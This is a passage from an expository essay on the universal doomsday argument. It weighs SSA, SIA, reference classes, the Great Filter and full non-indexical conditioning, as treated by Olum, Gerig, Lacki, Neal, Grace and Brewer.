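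Settlement could also create new dangers. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* discusses self-replicating probes, machines that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. A single hostile civilization could use them to find and destroy all others in its galaxy. This scenario is speculative, but it would be a universal doom, and spreading to more planets would offer little protection against it. Colonies would help more against disasters confined to one planet, so their value depends on which kind of disaster keeps f low, if disasters keep it low at all.

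Mogensen raises a more basic doubt about whether we can influence the outcome, using a different doomsday argument. Suppose that 10 billion people live during a dangerous period in which they can affect whether humanity survives, which makes them unusually important. They would be 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, finding yourself among them is a thousand times as likely if humanity ends early, which would cut a 95% confidence in survival to about 2%. To avoid this conclusion, Mogensen prefers to infer that we have much less influence over the long-run future than we thought, and so are not especially important. Mogensen is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would still be a high priority in that case.

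This way out doesn't work against the universal argument, which relies on our birth rank, not our importance. Someone who decided that we have almost no influence would still rate our chances just as low, and would have less reason to try to improve them.

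## Whether the argument survives other ways of counting observers

If you accept SIA as well as SSA, your existence is evidence about f even before you consider your birth rank. Suppose your theories agree that the universe holds K civilizations. If a fraction f of them last, the universe contains K × N_S × [1 + f(R − 1)] people, and SIA multiplies the prior for each f by that number. The probability of an early birth is 1/[1 + f(R − 1)], so updating on your early birth, D, divides by the same bracketed factor. This leaves K × N_S, the number of early people, which is the same for every f. The two updates therefore cancel, and neither your beliefs about f nor your forecast for humanity changes.

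In the earlier two-theory example, you started at 999 to 1 in favour of the hopeful theory. The hopeful universe holds about 450,000 times as many people as the bleak one, so SIA raises the odds to about 450 million to 1. Updating on your early birth then brings them back to 999 to 1, so humanity's chance of a long future stays at about 90% instead of falling to 0.2%.

This cancellation, unlike that of the classic argument, gives weight to people in different possible universes, only one of which is real. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is legitimate, and assume in their calculations that it is not.

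### Is existence evidence?

Olum defends SIA by treating the coin toss between ten rooms (heads) and a thousand (tails) as an experiment. If the experimenter draws her subjects at random from a huge pool, your presence is evidence for tails, and you should reason as SIA requires. If she had promised to include you however the coin landed, your presence would not be evidence either way, and you should use SSA alone. The doomsday argument requires such a promise, but she can make it to at most ten people, so on tails at least 990 subjects could not reason this way. We also have no evidence that any of us were bound to exist. The analogy is weakest in assuming a pool, since nobody drew us from a stock of unborn people.

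Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. Before the physicists can run the experiment that would decide between them, a philosopher who accepts SIA announces that the second theory is a trillion times more likely.

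Olum thinks the philosopher is right if the theories were equally credible beforehand, but they might not be. If a stranger offers to repay your dollar tenfold tomorrow, you might put the chance of repayment below 10%, and if he offers ten million dollars, you might put it below one in ten million. Perhaps we should likewise distrust a theory in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion. This discount would have to apply only to the size of the universe, because applying it to the extra people in long-lived civilizations as well would undo SIA's correction and bring the universal argument back.

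Gerig replies that people who reject SIA are presumptuous too. Suppose we find traces of an extinct alien civilization, and two equally plausible theories differ by a factor of a trillion in how many members it had. Under SSA alone, you are about a trillion times as likely to be human if the civilization was the smaller one, so a philosopher could be almost certain that it was, without any further excavation. Adding SIA favors the theory with more observers by the same factor, which cancels this effect and leaves the two theories equally likely.

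The universal argument has the same form as this second verdict, since it favours universes with fewer late people because we are not among them. Anyone who rejects SIA because it settles cosmological questions by reasoning alone therefore has a similar reason to distrust the universal argument.

### A finite supply of possible people

Gerig accepts that existence is evidence but still defends the universal argument. The defence depends on the number of possible people, N, being finite. Each time a person comes into existence, it is as if someone drew one of the N at random and put them back. If x people exist in all, the probability that you are among them is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^x. When x is far below N, this is about x/N, so doubling the population doubles your chance of existing, as SIA requires. When x is far above N, you are almost certain to exist, and further people add almost nothing to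 that chance.

Gerig applies this to rooms that stand for birth ranks. A short-lived civilization fills ten rooms and a long-lived one fills a million. There is either one civilization or so many that every possible person almost surely exists somewhere. You give the four combinations equal priors and find yourself in room 7.

| Theory | Chance that you exist | Chance of room 7, if you exist | Posterior |
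|---|---|---|---|
| One short-lived civilization | 10/N | 1/10 | about 0 |
| Many short-lived civilizations | about 1 | 1/10 | 0.99999 |
| One long-lived civilization | 1,000,000/N | 1/1,000,000 | about 0 |
| Many long-lived civilizations | about 1 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.00001 |

Your existence rules out a single civilization, and your room number then favours short-lived ones.

This also gives Gerig an answer to the presumptuous philosopher, who must be sure that N exceeds a trillion trillion and that no other theory predicts enough people. If the experiment refuted the larger universe, it would be more reasonable for her to believe in the smaller one together with, for example, many quantum worlds than to accept that she exists by a trillion-to-one chance.

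Gerig states that the defence fails if the number of existing people is always far below N, however many civilizations there are. In that case, our existence keeps favouring larger populations, which cancels the doomsday shift. The defence therefore needs a vast population, because Gerig's estimate of N, based on the possible neural connections in a human brain, is 2 to the power of 10^15, a number with about 300 trillion digits. An infinite universe would meet this requirement, but a merely enormous one would not, such as the larger universe in Bostrom's story, whose population is a number with only 37 digits.

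### What makes someone the same person

Gerig's calculation also assumes that your current instance is a random draw from all the instances of you. The chance of room 7 in a long-lived civilization is one in a million only if instances of you appear in late rooms as often as in early ones. Gerig therefore needs a loose notion of identity, under which you could have had red hair or been born on Jupiter and still been the same possible person.

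This fits poorly with the estimate of N. Neural connections store memories, and you remember living on a planet whose inhabitants have not yet settled others. If another instance of you must share those memories, then all your instances are early, unless some are deceived. Given that you exist, your early birth is then certain on every theory, so it doesn't favour one theory over another. Identity could instead depend on something like a genome, which might recur in any era, but the calculation would still work only if it recurred equally often at every birth rank.

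Lacki arrives at the same choice while developing a framework that separates beliefs about what the world is like from beliefs about where you are in it. In the simplest version, an early birth counts against long-lived civilizations in a vast cosmos if any possible person could be born at any rank, but not if each possible person belongs to one rank. Lacki finds the first option physically improbable, since you, with all your memories, would have to be the first human as often as you are someone living in 2021.

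Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes updating on everything you remember, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists", leaving out that this someone is you. The rule needs no reference class, and it usually gives the same results as SSA and SIA together. If each early person has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories, and late people have practically none, the chance that someone has them is about K × N_S × ε. This does not depend on f, so the universal argument has no effect under this rule.

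This works only if the universe is too small to make exact duplicates of your memories likely. In a larger one, someone almost certainly has those memories on every theory, so the estimate of f still doesn't change, but ordinary evidence can't distinguish between theories either. For example, observers somewhere will have mismeasured the cosmic background radiation, so the fact that someone got a particular result tells us nothing about its true value. Neal sets these universes aside when solving the main puzzles and treats infinite ones separately. Yet Knobe and colleagues start from an infinite universe, and Gerig's defence needs one large enough to contain duplicates of people.

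### Why SIA may not restore optimism

SIA cancels the universal argument if K is the same on every theory. But SIA also favours theories on which more civilizations reach our stage, and the absence of visible aliens links that number to f. Something stops nearly every lifeless planet from producing a civilization that spreads visibly through space. This obstacle, known as the Great Filter, could lie behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, or ahead of us. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argues that SIA makes the filter much more likely to be ahead.

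Suppose there are a billion suitable planets, and one of them produces a civilization that spreads. On the early-filter theory, only one planet reaches our stage, and its civilization spreads. On the late-filter theory, a million planets reach our stage, and one of their civilizations spreads. An empty sky fits both theories about equally well. But a million times as many people live at our stage on the late-filter theory, so SSA and SIA together favour it by a million to one. If you began with even odds between the two theories, your estimate of humanity's chance of spreading falls from about 50% to two in a million.

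Rejecting SIA would not necessarily avoid the conclusion. With R at a billion, nearly everyone lives in the one civilization that spreads, so both universes have about the same population and SIA has almost no effect. SSA alone then favours the late filter by about a million to one. With R at only a thousand, SSA and SIA each contribute a factor of about a thousand. In the later *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace also concludes that SIA strengthens the doomsday shift in the filter scenario. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares three rival principles and finds that two always raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the result under SSA depends on the parameters. The absence of aliens also makes Neal somewhat pessimistic, though less than the doomsday argument would.

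Like the universal argument, Grace's reasoning works only if you already assign some probability to a very low f. If you were certain that at least one civilization in ten spreads, applying SIA could not lead you to expect a filter ahead of us more severe than that.

Another reply, *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, accepts SIA but disputes Grace's conclusion. A civilization that filled its galaxy could simulate enormous numbers of people who believe that they live early, so SIA would favour our being in such a simulation over there being a filter ahead of us. This reply avoids the prediction of doom only by treating our apparent place in history as an illusion.

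### Which observers to sample

Without SIA, the universal argument depends on the reference class, because only late people who belong to it should count toward R. If no late people belong, R is 1, an early birth is certain, and the argument fails. If one in a thousand belongs, an R of a billion falls to a million. Carol, who started with an even prior, would then put survival at 7.2% instead of 4.8%, while Ben, who thinks all civilizations share one fate, would consider survival a thousand times more likely than before.

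Neal objects that the choice of reference class expresses an ethical judgement, if it expresses anything, and so should not affect what we believe about extinction. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum considers excluding our successors from the class because their minds may differ too much from ours. For this to work, successors would have to differ that much in almost every civilization, since some civilizations might settle their galaxies without changing much. Olum writes that a given civilization might be unlikely to do so, but not as unlikely as one in a billion.

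Another proposal is to sample only people who wonder how large civilizations become, on the grounds that members of large ones already know. Olum compares this with the search for the Higgs particle. When the paper appeared in 2004, experiments had failed to find the particle at low masses, and this was evidence against those masses. If we left out every civilization that had already found it, failing to find it would not be evidence.

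We could also treat ourselves as a typical civilization rather than as typical individuals, so that large civilizations would get no extra weight. Olum replies by imagining that you get a letter inviting you to join an experiment with equal numbers of ten-person and thousand-person groups. You should expect to be in a large group, and discussing it with your group afterwards doesn't change that expectation.

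Olum keeps the assumption of random sampling but doubts the result. A civilization that settled a billion planets, each with ten billion people, would be about a billion times as populous as ours. Even if 90% of existing civilizations were small, only about one person in a hundred million would live in a small one. For our position to be ordinary, no more than about one civilization in a billion could grow large, which Olum finds hard to believe.

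The update is weaker than this suggests. With R at a billion, someone who starts with an even prior over f still ends up believing there is about a one in nine chance that more than a tenth of civilizations last. But before learning their birth rank, they would have put the chance of an early birth at only about one in 50 million, so Olum's worry remains. Under SIA, that chance falls to about one in 500 million, because SIA first shifts belief towards populous universes.

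### Can sampling avoid solipsism?

Lacki's charge that SSA leads to solipsism becomes more serious if we sample moments of experience instead of people. If a moment lasts 100 seconds, SSA multiplies the odds that only your present moment exists, relative to the ordinary view of the world, by about 3 × 10^17.

Yet Lacki also describes a way to keep SSA without becoming a solipsist. Suppose that only two people, Ann and Ben, could exist. Solipsism could then mean that only Ann exists or that only Ben does. When Ann finds that she exists, she rules out the second version, which halves the probability of solipsism. SSA also halves the probability that both exist, because she might have been Ben, so the odds between the two hypotheses don't change.

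This way of avoiding the conclusion doesn't work for birth ranks. A civilization can have early members without late ones, but not the reverse, so a short-lived civilization has no second version to rule out. The doomsday shift remains, even in a universe of many civilizations, because each one has early members. The charge of solipsism alone therefore doesn't refute the universal argument.

Lacki rejects this compromise for another reason. It penalizes populous theories because you might have been anyone in them, and keeps the penalty after you learn who you are. In Lacki's preferred version, you start with equal weights on all the positions you might occupy. Learning your birth rank moves all the weight to the matching positions and removes the penalty, so your beliefs about the world return to what they were. The same happens when there are many copies of humanity and their members are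 treated as interchangeable. Lacki acknowledges that the method still favours populous theories in some cases, assumes a finite number of positions, and shares weights among hypotheses in a way that has no clear justification beyond giving the right answers.

### A rule that keeps the sampling factor

Brewer and colleagues add a sampling step to Neal's rule, so the evidence is that a person with all of Alice's memories exists and that she is selected from all observers. They apply this modified rule to the human species, where it gives the usual doomsday factor of one over the total population, but the rule extends easily to many civilizations.

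Alice's memories include an early birth, so the chance that she exists is about K × N_S × ε, as under Neal's rule. The chance that she is selected, if she exists, is one over the total population, K × N_S × [1 + f(R − 1)]. Multiplying the two gives

ε / [1 + f(R − 1)].

Apart from the constant ε, this is P(D|f) from the 2013 paper, so the rule fully supports the universal argument. The expression no longer depends on K, so the rule doesn't share the presumptuous philosopher's preference for universes with more civilizations. The result also holds if a universe contains many duplicates of Alice and selecting any of them counts, because the same expression gives their share of the population.

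Brewer and colleagues think the reference-class problem disappears when we ask about proportions instead of population sizes, provided the class is large enough for the question. To estimate how many civilizations last, the class would have to include their late members. If Alice's class contained only herself, the sampling factor would drop out, leaving Neal's rule. They support this view with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory for later. They also accept a mild form of Lacki's conclusion, that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up much of the conscious population, and that solipsism fits this evidence best.

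"The Universal Doomsday Argument" justifies the sampling step with a thought experiment in which a professor writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories. Given the number of observers in the universe, the professor can't predict which of them is using the program. This assumes a single user, however many observers there are. If every observer ran the program, Alice would be among the users on any theory in which she exists, and the universal argument would lose the factor it depends on.
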